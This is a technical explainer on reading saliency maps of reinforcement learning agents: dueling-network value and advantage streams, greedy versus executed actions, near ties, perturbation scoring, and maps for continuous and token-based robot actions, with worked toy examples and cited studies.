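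For a saliency map the problem is worse than a wrong constant, because the amount can differ from frame to frame. Let $c(x)$ be any function of the picture at all:

$$V'(x) = V(x) + c(x), \qquad A'(x,a) = A(x,a) - c(x)$$

The Q-values are unchanged for every picture, but the gradient of the value stream is now $\nabla V + \nabla c$. If $c$ depended on the colour of the screen's border, a map of the value stream would highlight the border even though the border had no effect on any Q-value. A map of a Q-value avoids this problem because $c$ cancels out.

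### Two ways to pin down the streams

Wang and colleagues give two formulas that remove the ambiguity. One subtracts the highest advantage:

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \Big(A(s,a) - \max_{a'} A(s,a')\Big)$$

The bracket is zero for the action with the highest advantage and negative or zero for the rest. The highest Q-value therefore equals $V(s)$, as it should for an agent that always takes the greedy action. Adding a constant to every advantage no longer changes the Q-values, because the maximum changes by the same amount.

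The other formula subtracts the average advantage, with $n$ for the number of actions:

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \Big(A(s,a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a'} A(s,a')\Big)$$

Now the brackets add up to zero over all the actions. Averaging both sides over the actions leaves

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_a Q(s,a) = V(s)$$

so the value stream outputs the mean Q-value. Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues give this proof and prefer to call the two outputs a baseline and residuals, since "value" and "advantage" no longer describe them accurately. The mean Q-value is what the agent could expect if it picked its next action completely at random and followed its policy after that.

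Wang and colleagues subtracted the mean in all their reported experiments because it makes training more stable. Suppose the advantage stream raises its output for the best of three actions by 0.3. If the formula subtracts the maximum, the maximum also rises by 0.3, so the best action's Q-value doesn't change and the other two fall by 0.3. If it subtracts the mean, the mean rises by only 0.1, so the best action's Q-value rises by 0.2 and the other two fall by 0.1.

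The mean formula also makes each training step change the Q-values of all the actions in a state. Daley and colleagues worked out the effect of one step when each state's value and advantages are stored in separate table entries. If there are three actions and the step raises $V$ by 0.3, the advantage of the action taken rises by 0.2 and the other two advantages fall by 0.1 each. The Q-value of the action taken therefore rises by 0.5, and the other two Q-values rise by 0.2. In an ordinary table of Q-values, the step would change only the entry for the action taken.

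The drawback is that $V$ is no longer the value of the greedy policy. Wang and colleagues describe it as "off-target by a constant", but the offset is constant only across the actions in a given state and changes from state to state. It equals the highest Q-value minus the mean Q-value, which is $|x_2|$ in the toy network. A map of the value stream can therefore differ from a map of the highest Q-value in shape as well as in brightness.

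### Why the advantage stream is enough to find the action

Both formulas add the same amount to every advantage in a given state. When one Q-value is subtracted from another, that amount drops out:

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = A(s,a) - A(s,b)$$

So the actions have the same order whether a program ranks them by Q-value or by advantage, and the gaps between them are the same too. Here is the toy network at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, where the highest advantage is 0.5 and the mean is 0:

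| Action | Advantage stream | Q-value, mean subtracted | Q-value, maximum subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | 11 | 10.5 |
| Stay | 0 | 10.5 | 10 |
| Right | −0.5 | 10 | 9.5 |

"Left" is the greedy action in every column, with a value 0.5 higher than that of "stay". If the ball moves to the other side, so that $x_2 = -0.5$, the greedy action becomes "right". The score $x_1$ never changes the greedy action, because raising it from 1 to 3 adds 20 to all three Q-values and so preserves their order. The actions tie only at $x_2 = 0$, where many programs would return whichever action comes first in the list.

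The two columns of Q-values differ here because both were computed from the same streams and only the last step changed. Two trained networks would more likely have similar Q-values and different streams, because both would learn to predict the same returns. If the correct Q-values were 11, 10.5 and 10, the value stream would have to output 11 in the network that subtracts the maximum and 10.5 in the network that subtracts the mean.

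For a dueling network, the search for the greedy action can therefore be as short as

```
best = argmax(advantage_stream(x))
```

Wang and colleagues make the same point about acting, and they picked the action this way when they drew saliency maps of the two streams. But this shortcut finds only the action. If the attribution target is the action's Q-value, the map must be computed through both streams and the step that combines them. If the target is the action's advantage, one has to choose between the advantage stream's raw output and the value after subtraction. In the toy network, the raw advantage of "left" is 0.5. It stays 0.5 after subtracting the mean but becomes zero after subtracting the maximum.

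A more recent design by Daley and colleagues returns to the plain sum $Q = V + A$ and adds a training penalty that grows with the sum of the squares of $V and all the advantages$. Many pairs of value and advantages still fit the same Q-values, but training favours the pair with the smallest sum of squares. For Q-values of 11, 10.5 and 10, that pair is a value of 7.875 and advantages of 3.125, 2.625 and 2.125. This version scored higher than both the ordinary and the dueling network in all five simplified games. Its value stream outputs neither the highest Q-value nor the mean, and all its advantages can be positive, so a map of either stream has to be read differently from the same map of Wang and colleagues' network.

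The 2026 paper by Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues does away with the value stream altogether. Its network outputs one number $z_a$ per action, and a final layer without weights adds a multiple of their average to each of them. In the paper's main setting this amounts to adding their sum:

$$Q(s,a) = z_a + \sum_{a'} z_{a'}$$

With $z$ equal to 3.125, 2.625 and 2.125, adding the sum, 7.875, to each value again gives Q-values of 11, 10.5 and 10. The greedy action is still the one with the largest $z_a$, but the network no longer has a separate state value to draw a map of. The layer improved the ordinary deep Q-network's overall performance on the 57 Atari games.

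## When the greedy action is not the one taken, or barely wins

An agent doesn't always take its greedy action, and a person who asks "why did it do that?" usually means the action they saw. So it helps to distinguish the greedy action from the *executed* action, which the agent took, and the *most probable* action, which its policy is most likely to choose in that state.

An ε-greedy agent is most likely to take the greedy action, but it sometimes takes another. With ε = 0.05 and four actions, a random draw still lands on the greedy action a quarter of the time, so 0.05 × 3/4 = 3.75% of the agent's choices aren't greedy. Suppose the agent moves right in the Breakout frame above, where "left" has the highest Q-value. Neither a map for "left" nor a map for "right" explains the move, because the agent chose it at random rather than from anything on the screen.

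An A3C agent usually samples its action from the probabilities it outputs. Suppose these are 0.40 for "left", 0.35 for "do nothing" and 0.25 for "right". In about six out of ten such frames, the agent does something other than "left", its most probable action. If it does nothing, a saliency map for that action shows which parts of the frame made its probability 0.35 rather than, say, 0.10. This partly explains what happened, but not why the agent sampled that action instead of another. The drone study described earlier used the action taken as its target.

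The maps for two of these actions can look alike even where a region affects their probabilities in opposite directions. If some region adds 0.1 to the logit for "left" and nothing to the others, the probability of "left" rises by about 0.024, while "do nothing" loses about 0.014 and "right" about 0.010. A signed map shows this region as positive for "left" and negative for "do nothing", but a map that shows only magnitudes is bright there for both actions.

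Some actor-critic agents have a critic that estimates a Q-value for each action. Training moves the actor towards the actions the critic rates highly, but the actor can lag behind, so the most probable action may not have the highest Q-value. The possible combinations look like this:

| Agent | Highest Q-value | Most probable | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, after a random draw | Left | Left | Right |
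| A3C, sampling from its policy | None computed | Left | Do nothing |
| Actor with a critic that rates actions | Do nothing | Left | Left |

Someone who wants to know what a Q-network has learned to prefer should explain the greedy action. If the question is why the agent lost a ball, the map should explain the executed action, after a check on whether that action was random. For an agent that still samples its actions in deployment, the most probable action describes its typical behaviour, but if that action has a probability of only 0.40, the figure should appear beside the map, since the agent usually does something else.

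Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, avoid the problem by explicitly assuming that the agent is exploiting what it has learned, so it plays the action with the highest expected reward. This suits Stockfish, the chess program in most of their examples, which searches for its best move and plays it. It fits their Atari agents less well because those were A3C agents, which don't estimate the expected reward of each action. The nearest equivalent for them is the most probable action.

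But their method can also explain actions other than the top-ranked one. For one chess position, they drew a map for each of the three best moves. Only the map for moving the queen to d4 highlighted the pawn on g7, which the queen would protect from there.

### When two actions are almost equally good

In many frames the greedy action's Q-value is only slightly higher than the next highest. Wang and colleagues measured the action gap, the difference between the highest and second-highest Q-values, in a Double DQN agent trained on Seaquest. Across the states the agent visited, the gap averaged about 0.04, while the average state value was about 15. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an action that delayed all later rewards by one step would lower the value by 1% of 15, or 0.15. The choice between the two best actions therefore typically matters less than a one-step delay, probably because the agent can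 correct most moves a moment later.

Wang and colleagues point out that with such a small gap, a little noise in the training updates can reorder the actions and make the policy switch abruptly. They argue that the dueling network's separate advantage stream makes it robust to this, but they don't present this as a measured result.

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, found that a deep Q-network trained on Atari changes its greedy action in a large fraction of states within a few updates. The effect wasn't limited to particular algorithms or environments, and they think the most likely cause is the high variance of deep-learning updates. Two copies of an agent saved moments apart may therefore have different greedy actions in the same frame, so saliency maps of those actions may differ even if the network has hardly changed.

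The toy dueling network from the previous section shows how much a switch can change a map. With the mean subtracted, its Q-values are $10x_1 + 2x_2$ for "left", $10x_1 + x_2$ for "stay" and $10x_1$ for "right". Here they are at $x_1 = 1$, just before and just after the ball crosses the middle of the paddle:

| Ball position $x_2$ | Left | Stay | Right | Greedy action | Gradient of its Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
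| 0.01 | 10.02 | 10.01 | 10 | Left | (10, 2) |
| −0.01 | 9.98 | 9.99 | 10 | Right | (10, 0) |

The highest Q-value falls by only 0.02, but the ball's gradient drops from 2 to 0. In both frames, only the ball's position decides between left and right, yet someone who saw just the two heatmaps might conclude that the agent had stopped tracking the ball. At the three-way tie, where $x_2 = 0$, the map could show a gradient of (10, 2), (10, 1) or (10, 0).

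The gradient doesn't always jump at a tie. If the same two streams feed a network that subtracts the maximum advantage, the greedy Q-value equals the output of the value stream, and its gradient is (10, 1) on both sides of the tie.

A simple precaution is to print the action gap next to the map and, when the gap is small, to draw maps for both leading actions. If the maps agree, it hardly matters which action is explained. If they differ, a single map would hide a nearly equal alternative that rests on different evidence. Pong's duplicate actions make near ties especially likely.

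### When hiding part of the input changes the winner

If blurring a region makes a different action the best one, a perturbation map should still score the original action $a^*$, as the previous section explained. A program that looks for the new winner computes a different score:

$$S_{\text{recomputed}}(i) = Q(x,a^*) - \max_a Q(x^{(i)},a)$$

In the altered frame, the highest Q-value is at least the Q-value of $a^*$. Recomputing the action can therefore only lower the score, and it does so only where hiding the region changed the decision.

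The recomputed score measures how much the best available value falls when the region disappears, so it describes the state as a whole and does not explain the action "left".

In board games, hiding a piece can make an action unavailable. Puri and colleagues hide chess pieces by removing them one at a time, and a missing piece can't move, so they compare only the moves that are legal in both positions. Their score, SARFA, uses a softmax over the moves' Q-values, so each move's share depends on which other moves are included. Suppose the softmax gives three moves 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the piece that makes the second move is removed. Even if the values of the other two moves stay the same, the first move's share rises to 0.40/0.65, or about 0.62. The piece would seem to have counted against the first move, when it only offered an alternative. If the softmax includes only the two shared moves,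 the first move's share is 0.62 both before and after the removal, and the piece's score is zero.

This rule doesn't help when the removed piece is the one that makes the explained move. In one of the paper's examples, Stockfish sacrifices its queen on h7, and the map highlights the queen along with a rook and a bishop. Without the queen, the move is impossible and there is no second value to subtract, so the program presumably follows a separate convention for this case. Puri and colleagues never remove a king, because the resulting position would be illegal. A king without a highlight on their maps therefore hasn't been tested and may still be important.

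### Actions that are numbers

An agent that steers a car can choose from a continuous range of angles instead of ranking a list of actions. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (Vasco, Seno and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that beat the fastest of more than 130,000 human players in each of three time trials. Ten times a second, it outputs a change in steering angle of up to 3° in either direction and a number between −1 and 1 for throttle and brake. Its policy is a truncated Gaussian, a bell curve cut off at the limits of the allowed range.

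Their maps explain the mean of this curve for one number at a time. The mean is the closest thing to a greedy action because it lies at the peak of the curve, and actions sampled during training would fall around it. A map could also explain the width of the curve, showing what makes the steering more variable.

Vasco and colleagues computed a Grad-CAM map from the last convolutional layer, which has only 4 × 4 cells. They then multiplied it by the gradient of the steering number with respect to each pixel, after removing the negative values. The maps highlighted the horizon and distant trees on straights, and the nearby kerbs in tight bends. They also highlighted the rear-view mirror, which the agent used but did not need, since agents trained with the mirror blacked out could still beat the fastest human.

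Removing negative gradients makes sense for a class score, where a positive gradient is evidence for the class. The sign of a steering output gives the direction of the turn, and a positive gradient only means that brightening the pixel would increase the output. Suppose positive outputs mean right and the agent is turning left, with an output of −2°. If brightening a kerb would make the output more negative, the kerb supports the left turn, but its gradient is negative, so the map leaves it out. The map keeps only the pixels that would make the left turn less sharp if they were brighter.

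The target in *STAR* avoids this by measuring an action along its own fixed direction. For a single number, this amounts to flipping the sign when the output is negative, so −2° becomes a score of 2 and support for a left turn counts as positive. However, *STAR* first averages the robot's planned actions, which can cancel out. If a robot plans to move one centimetre left and then one centimetre right, the average is zero and has no direction to explain.

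Another option is to measure how far the action moves and ignore the direction. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, blur random sets of image regions, recompute the robot's action each time, and credit the hidden regions with the squared distance between the new action and the original. Recomputing is correct here because the score compares the actions themselves. They justify the squared distance by assuming that the policy is a Gaussian with a fixed width $\sigma$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is then

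$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\lVert \mu - \mu' \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the mean actions before and after. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a change from −2° to −1° gives 2, and so does a change from −2° to −3°. The map shows that a region mattered to the turn but not whether it made the turn sharper or gentler.

A single Gaussian also describes some robots' actions badly. Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026) note in *GRAF-VLA* that the distribution of a robot's actions often has several peaks. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, the average of those actions would steer it into the obstacle. As in a near tie between discrete actions, a small change in the image may switch the robot from one side to the other.

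They study a policy that can represent several peaks. It starts from random noise and refines it into a plan of 50 actions over 32 steps, so the same image can lead to different plans. When they hide part of the image, they start both runs from the same noise, so that the difference between the plans comes from the image. Their attribution target is the sum of the squared outputs over all the refinement steps:

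$$\phi = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert f_\theta(Z_t, C, t) \rVert^2$$

$Z_t$ is the partly refined plan, $C$ is the information from the images, the instruction and the robot's own state, and $T$ is the number of steps. The target covers the whole plan, but in one of the two test environments the robot executes only the first 15 of the 50 actions before it looks again and makes a new plan. There, the robot never takes most of the actions used to compute the map.

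### Robots that output action tokens

Many recent robot policies turn continuous control back into a choice from a list. They are *vision-language-action models*, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Some output *tokens*, the units in which language models produce text. *Discrete Diffusion VLA* (2025) describes a common scheme that divides the range of each movement into 256 bins and uses seven tokens per time step: three for the arm's change of position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) describes the same seven outputs in OpenVLA, a widely used open model.

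When an action consists of several tokens, picking the most probable token at every step doesn't always produce the most probable action. Suppose a model gives its first token a 0.6 chance of being A and a 0.4 chance of being B. The best second token has a probability of 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. The greedy sequence starts with A and has a probability of 0.30, while the best sequence starting with B has a probability of 0.36.

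When two action tokens stand for neighbouring bins, which one wins a near tie barely affects the arm, because both represent almost the same movement. A saliency map of one bin's probability can still be bright wherever changing the image would shift probability to the neighbouring bin.

Most of the work from 2026 explains the output the model selected and keeps that output fixed. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (2026), on robots that follow spoken-style route directions, uses the logit of the selected action. *Look Before Acting* (2026) computes gradients for the predicted action in three types of vision-language-action model. *Resolving State-Representation Mismatch* (2026) retains the selected action and runs the model again for one token to get the gradients. It calls its maps action-conditioned because the selected action can change between steps, so consecutive maps may explain different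 actions.

When an action consists of several tokens, the target has to combine them. Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, use the average log-probability of the tokens the model originally generated:

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(y_j \mid \text{input})$$

Here $y_j$ is the $j$-th of $n$ tokens. The logarithm gives extra weight to tokens the model was unsure about. Raising a probability from 0.10 to 0.11 adds 0.095 to the sum, while raising one from 0.90 to 0.91 adds 0.011. One uncertain token can therefore dominate an action's saliency map even if the model was confident about the other tokens.

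Sun, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Do Navigation VLA Models Ground What They Are Told?*, needed targets for eight navigation models with different kinds of output. For models that output tokens, they used the log-probabilities of the original tokens. For models that output *waypoints*, positions for the robot to move through, they multiplied the waypoints by a fixed copy of the original ones, much as *STAR* does. They also painted over parts of the image and measured how far each model's output moved from its original prediction. Blanking whole frames changed the output on average in all 23 set-ups. In only six set-ups, painting over the landmark named in the instruction had a clearly larger effect than painting over a region of the same shape elsewhere.

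Makowski and colleagues used gradient maps, which explain a fixed action (the original tokens), and perturbation maps, which use a recomputed one. The perturbation maps, adapted from the method of Zhang and colleagues, compare the robot's original path with the path it chooses after part of the image is blurred. At 200 decision points, they marked the regions that a person would consider important and checked how much of each map's brightest 1% fell inside those regions. The figure was 66% for the perturbation maps and 52% for the gradient maps with the model CorrectNav, and 48% and 47% with NaVILA.

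They suggest that gradients may fade as they pass back through such large networks. The difference in targets could also contribute. These models choose among moving forward, turning left, turning right and stopping. If blurring a doorway lowers the probability of "forward" from 0.9 to 0.6, the gradient method's target changes, but a robot that takes the most probable action follows the same path, so the doorway scores zero on a measure of path change. If "forward" leads by only 0.40 to 0.35, a slight blur almost anywhere could change the path.

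## What a heatmap of the greedy action's value shows

The usual heatmap for a Q-network explains the Q-value of the greedy action. If the agent always takes the greedy action, this Q-value is also the state value. The heatmap therefore shows what makes the whole situation look good or bad, and only a small part of it may show why the chosen action scores higher than the others.

### Why the two maps are the same

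As explained earlier, when one action, $a^*$, has a strictly higher Q-value than the others in frame $x$, the highest Q-value and the Q-value of $a^*$ have the same gradient:

$$\nabla_x \max_a Q(x,a) = \nabla_x Q(x,a^*)$$

The left-hand side is the gradient of the state value, because an agent that always takes the greedy action has $V(x) = \max_a Q(x,a)$. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation also give the same map for the state value and the greedy action's value, since they start from the same network output. The argument fails only when two or more actions tie exactly for the highest value.

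The toy dueling network makes the consequence easy to see. Its inputs are the score, $x_1$, and the ball's position, $x_2$, and it subtracts the mean advantage. The table gives the gradient of each Q-value, and how far each Q-value falls from its level at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$ when one input is hidden (set to zero):

| Action | Q-value | Gradient (score, ball) | Fall with score hidden | Fall with ball hidden |
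|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | $10x_1 + 2x_2$ | (10, 2) | 10 | 1 |
| Stay | $10x_1 + x_2$ | (10, 1) | 10 | 0.5 |
| Right | $10x_1$ | (10, 0) | 10 | 0 |

The greedy action is "left", and on its gradient map the score is five times as bright as the ball, even though the score can't affect the choice of action. The maps for the other two actions look similar, with a bright score and a ball that is fainter or missing.

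The map for "left" explains well why the agent expects a return of 11 from moving left, since 10 of the 11 comes from the score. It explains little about why the agent moved left rather than right, and might lead a reader to think that the agent uses the score to choose its direction.

Real networks may be less lopsided. But in Seaquest the action gap is tiny compared with the average state value, which suggests that the best actions there share most of their Q-value. This doesn't prove that their maps are alike, since two functions can have similar values but different slopes.

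With a perturbation method the two maps can differ, though only in some places. The score of region $i$ splits into two parts:

$$S(i) = \Big(V(x) - V(x^{(i)})\Big) + \Big(\max_a Q(x^{(i)},a) - Q(x^{(i)},a^*)\Big)$$

The first bracket is the fall in the state value when region $i$ is hidden. The second is how far the value of $a^*$ is below that of the best action in the altered frame, and it is zero unless hiding the region changes the best action. Wherever the best action stays the same, a perturbation map of the greedy action's value is therefore a map of the state value. In the earlier Breakout example, blurring the ball made "right" the best action but left the state value at 3.4, so all of the 0.4 score came from the second bracket.

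### Object saliency

The best-known use of the greedy action's Q-value with a perturbation method is object saliency, from *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*. It hides one object at a time by painting over it in the background colour:

$$w = Q(s,a^*) - Q(s_o,a^*)$$

Here $s_o$ is the frame without object $o$. The map shades each object by its $w$. The paper allots two runs of the network to each object, although the Q-value of the original frame has to be computed only once.

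The researchers find the objects by sliding a small picture of each type across the frame and looking for matches. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Sycara and Iyer, 2018) tested this method on 100 hand-labelled frames from each of five games. In Ms. Pac-Man, it found 92% of the objects with no false matches. The objects it missed can't appear on a map, however much they matter to the agent.

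Li and colleagues also trained the agent on rewards divided by the largest one in the game, because counting every positive reward as 1, as Mnih and colleagues did, makes it hard to distinguish objects that are worth different amounts. Reward scaling directly affects the shading because $w$ is measured in units of return.

The paper's labels, "good" for an object with a positive $w$ and "bad" for one with a negative $w$, describe the object's effect on the state value better than its effect on the choice of action. Suppose Ms. Pac-Man goes right, with a Q-value of 8 for "right" and 7 for "left", and there is a cherry to her left that she could also fetch later. Without the cherry, the values are 7.5 and 5.5. The map for "right" shows the cherry as good, with $w = 0.5$, but the cherry adds 1.5 to the value of "left" and so cuts the lead of "right" from 2 to 1.

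Forty people took part in an experiment on whether these maps help. In the first task, they watched a five-second clip of Ms. Pac-Man twice, saw three frames of object saliency maps, and judged whether the maps came from that clip. The mismatched maps came from clips in which the character was in the same part of the maze but moved differently. Participants were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and improved from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second.

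The second task was to predict her next move. The group that saw object saliency maps got 58.0% right and the group that saw ordinary screenshots got 56.5%, which isn't a significant difference. Results varied a lot between trials. In one, she carried on down towards the pellets, as 60% of the group with maps expected, while 75% of the screenshot group expected her to turn left for a cherry. In another, the screenshot group did better.

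This is roughly what one would expect if the maps reveal more about the agent's prospects than about its next move. But the experiment can't confirm it, because the maps also left out the maze walls and didn't make clear what each object was. A fair test would show people maps of two different targets in the same format.

Object saliency can still expose a bad estimate. Li and colleagues compared two Double DQN agents, one of which received object positions as extra input, on 1,000 frames from a person's game. The agents chose the same action in 98% of the frames. In one of the remaining frames, a ghost was just to the left of Ms. Pac-Man. The agent without object positions chose to go left, and its map highlighted a pellet on that side but not the ghost. The agent with object positions chose to go right, and its map highlighted the ghost.

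The first map is informative because it explains the value of going left. A ghost in the way should lower that value a lot, but removing the ghost seems to have made little difference. The comparison between the maps is weaker because one explains "left" and the other "right". The ordinary agent might have taken the ghost into account when it estimated the value of going right.

### Separating the state's value from the action's advantage

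Any Q-value is the sum of the mean Q-value in that state and the action's distance from the mean:

$$Q(x,a^*) = m(x) + \big(Q(x,a^*) - m(x)\big), \qquad m(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_a Q(x,a)$$

The second term is the *centred advantage*. Gradients add up in the same way, so the map of a Q-value also splits in two. In the toy network, the gradient for "left" is

$$(10, 2) = (10, 1) + (0, 1)$$

The mean Q-value accounts for all of the heatmap's brightness on the score and half of its brightness on the ball. The centred advantage depends only on the ball, which is the only thing that affects the choice of action.

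A dueling network that subtracts the mean advantage computes these two terms in its own layers. One that subtracts the maximum divides the same Q-value differently, leaving the greedy action with an advantage of zero. Suppose two trained networks, one of each type, had learned the toy network's Q-values. With the ball to the left of the paddle, their gradients would be:

| | Value stream | Advantage of "left" after subtraction | Q-value of "left" |
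|---|---|---|---|
| Mean subtracted | (10, 1) | (0, 1) | (10, 2) |
| Maximum subtracted | (10, 2) | (0, 0) | (10, 2) |

The two agents would play identically and have identical Q-value maps, but a gradient map of the chosen action's advantage would be blank for the second network. Someone who didn't know which formula the network used might conclude that nothing on the screen influenced the choice.

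A perturbation map of that advantage equals the second bracket in the formula for $S(i)$ above, so it highlights regions where hiding them would make another action better. In the second network, a change to the picture that moved the ball from $x_2 = 0.5$ to $x_2 = -0.5$ would lower the advantage of "left" from 0 to −1. Moving the ball only to $x_2 = 0.1$ would leave the advantage at 0.

The raw output of the advantage stream, before any subtraction, is a worse target. Adding $4x_1$ to all three raw advantages in the toy network also adds $4x_1$ to their mean, so the subtraction removes the change and every Q-value stays the same. But the raw advantage of "left" becomes $x_2 + 4x_1$, and its gradient changes from (0, 1) to (4, 1). A map of this gradient would show the score as four times as bright as the ball, although the network plays exactly as before.

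Training doesn't remove such a common term. In a network that subtracts the mean, the gradients with respect to the raw advantages sum to zero at each training step. With plain gradient descent, the average of the last layer's weights over the actions therefore stays at its random initial value, so every raw advantage contains the same random mixture of the stream's learned features. This mixture may be small, but the differences between actions in a game like Seaquest are small too.

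All of this follows by algebra from the two formulas that Wang and colleagues published, so it holds whatever game the network plays. The remedy is to subtract the mean before making the map. The subtraction works on the Q-values themselves, so an ordinary deep Q-network will do as well as a dueling one:

```
best   = argmax(q_values(x))            # once, on the unaltered input
target = function(x2): q_values(x2)[best] - mean(q_values(x2))
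```

The centred advantage still depends on an arbitrary choice of which actions to include in the mean. If the toy network had a fourth button that also moved the paddle left, the mean Q-value would be $10x_1 + 1.25x_2$ and the ball's gradient in the centred advantage of "left" would fall from 1 to 0.75. Some Atari games have many such duplicate joystick actions.

### Maps of the value and advantage streams

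Wang and colleagues drew the first maps of the two streams in 2015, for an agent that plays the driving game Enduro. They used the absolute size of two gradients:

$$|\nabla_s V(s)|, \qquad \big|\nabla_s A\big(s, \arg\max_{a'} A(s,a')\big)\big|$$

Their network subtracts the mean advantage, so the first map is a map of the mean Q-value. The second, as they write it, uses the advantage stream's raw output, which may include a common term like the one just described.

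They published both maps for two moments in a race. With no cars close ahead, the value map was bright on the displayed score and on the road, especially near the horizon, where new cars appear, while the advantage map was almost dark. In the other frame, a car was immediately in front, and the advantage map was bright there. This fits the reasoning behind their design. Much like $x_1$ in the toy network, the displayed score can help to predict the return without helping to steer.

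Two frames are weak evidence for a general division of labour, even if they fit it well. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) also found that the displayed score was bright in a game similar to Pac-Man. They collected 46 claims about agents that 11 papers had drawn from saliency maps. Only three of the claims had any further experimental evidence, and none of the 21 based on gradient maps did.

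Rosynski and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2020 for Breakout and Seaquest, mainly with guided backpropagation, and used the same frame for both streams. In Breakout, the value stream's map was stronger at the top of the wall, where the ball was about to break through and earn a lot of points. The advantage stream's map was stronger on the paddle, though they call this difference slight. These Breakout maps come from a single frame.

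The Seaquest agent never learned to surface for oxygen. Yet in a frame where the oxygen had run out, the value map highlighted the oxygen bar. Rosynski and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned to associate the bar with the end of the game but had not learned what to do about it.

A value estimate can fall as the oxygen runs out even if no action seems better than the others. Weitkamp and colleagues' maps of a Seaquest agent explained only the chosen action's logit, so the network's value estimate might still have depended on the oxygen bar.

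The value map alone shows only that the value stream was sensitive to those pixels, not whether they raised or lowered the value. It doesn't show that the agent predicted the game would end. A more direct test would be to paint a full oxygen bar into the frame and check that the value rises.

For the same agent, the map of the advantage stream was bright on a fish at the submarine's own depth and nearly dark on two others. The agent had learned to stay at one depth and shoot whatever appeared to its left or right. Rosynski and colleagues took the dark fish as a sign that it had memorised a routine and would cope badly if the fish moved differently. They may be right, but they didn't test this. The two fish may also be dark because fish at other depths have little bearing on the next move, which wouldn't indicate a fault in the agent.

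They also trained a better Seaquest agent, a dueling network with memory and an attention mechanism, which scored 9,521 points. In one frame, this agent had collected all six divers, which earns a bonus when the submarine surfaces. The row of collected divers stood out more on the value map than on the advantage map.

The most convincing result is that the maps helped Rosynski and colleagues find two programming errors. An early version of this network scored between 3,000 and 3,500 points, about as many as a standard attention network, so the errors were not apparent from the score. The maps showed that the advantage stream had clearly learned something, while the gradients of the value stream were strong but chaotic. The researchers then found a wrongly connected layer on the value side and a fault in the step that merges the streams. The maps had led to a prediction that could be checked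 in the code, and it was correct. A map of the Q-value alone would have mixed the two streams.

The agent's choice depends only on the advantage stream, which may help to explain how it could play tolerably with a faulty value stream.

### Looking for the action in the picture

Rosynski and colleagues also wanted to see which objects influenced a particular move. They expected the Grad-CAM map for an action to emphasise a fish when the submarine swam towards or away from it. They found no visible connection between the highlights and the action taken in either game. They suggest that averaging the feature maps may have made the differences too small to see.

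If their target for the Q-networks was the Q-value, as it seems to have been, there is another likely reason. Up to the final ReLU, Grad-CAM simply adds things up, so the map of a Q-value is the map of the mean Q-value plus the map of the centred advantage. Take one channel that responds to fish, with invented weights:

| Target | Weight for "up" | Weight for "down" | Cell with value 2, "up" | Cell with value 2, "down" |
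|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Q-value | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Centred advantage | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Q-value | 0.51 | 0.49 | 1.02 | 0.98 |

Nobody could see the difference between 1.02 and 0.98 on the maps of the two Q-values. Maps of the centred advantage would show the fish for "up" and, after ReLU, leave it dark for "down".

This can't be the whole explanation. Rosynski and colleagues also used Grad-CAM on A3C agents, whose actor doesn't output Q-values, and report no action-specific highlights there either. They mostly applied Grad-CAM to the first convolutional layer, which detects simple patterns and may respond to every fish in the same way. Their Grad-CAM maps of Seaquest also missed the oxygen bar and the collected divers, which guided backpropagation did highlight.

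The later *Action Q-Transformer* (Itaya, Yamashita and colleagues, 2023) is designed to give each action its own map. It is a dueling network built from attention layers, which compute weights that set how much each part of the picture contributes to the next layer. Its encoder feeds the value stream, and its decoder processes the picture separately for each action and feeds the advantage stream. The network then subtracts the mean advantage, as Wang and colleagues' network does.

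Its maps do differ between actions. In a frame of Breakout, the decoder's maps for "left" and "right" were bright on the corresponding sides of the paddle. In Seaquest, the maps for two diagonal moves highlighted different fish. The encoder's map highlighted fish throughout, but the oxygen gauge only when oxygen was running out. The highlighting of the gauge resembles the value map of Rosynski and colleagues, although this agent did learn to refill its oxygen.

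The maps show attention weights rather than gradients, so a part of the picture can receive a large weight and still have little effect on the network's output. The two blocks also aren't fully separate. The decoder works from the encoder's output, so whatever the encoder picks out can influence the advantages as well as the state value. Itaya and colleagues also chose the frames, and showed only four of Seaquest's 18 actions. Their pictures make it plausible that an agent's network holds action-specific information that a Q-value map doesn't show, but they don't measure how much.

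### Actor and critic maps

An actor-critic agent has separate outputs for the action it chooses and the return it expects. The critic's saliency map corresponds to the map of a greedy action's Q-value, since both explain an estimate of the return. The actor's map is closer to that of an advantage.

Greydanus and colleagues found that their actor and critic maps usually highlighted different regions, and they watched three episodes of 2,000 frames to see how the maps changed over time. In Space Invaders, the actor's map first highlighted one alien while the agent was aiming. After the agent fired, the critic's map highlighted the same alien, just before the reward arrived. This order makes sense because the agent has nothing more to decide about that target after firing, but the expected points still depend on it.

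In Breakout, the critic's saliency map was dim until the agent began to tunnel through the wall. Twenty frames later, the map was bright on the far left of the bricks, and it stayed bright there for the next 70 frames. Greydanus and colleagues describe the agent as switching into a "tunneling mode" within a single frame.

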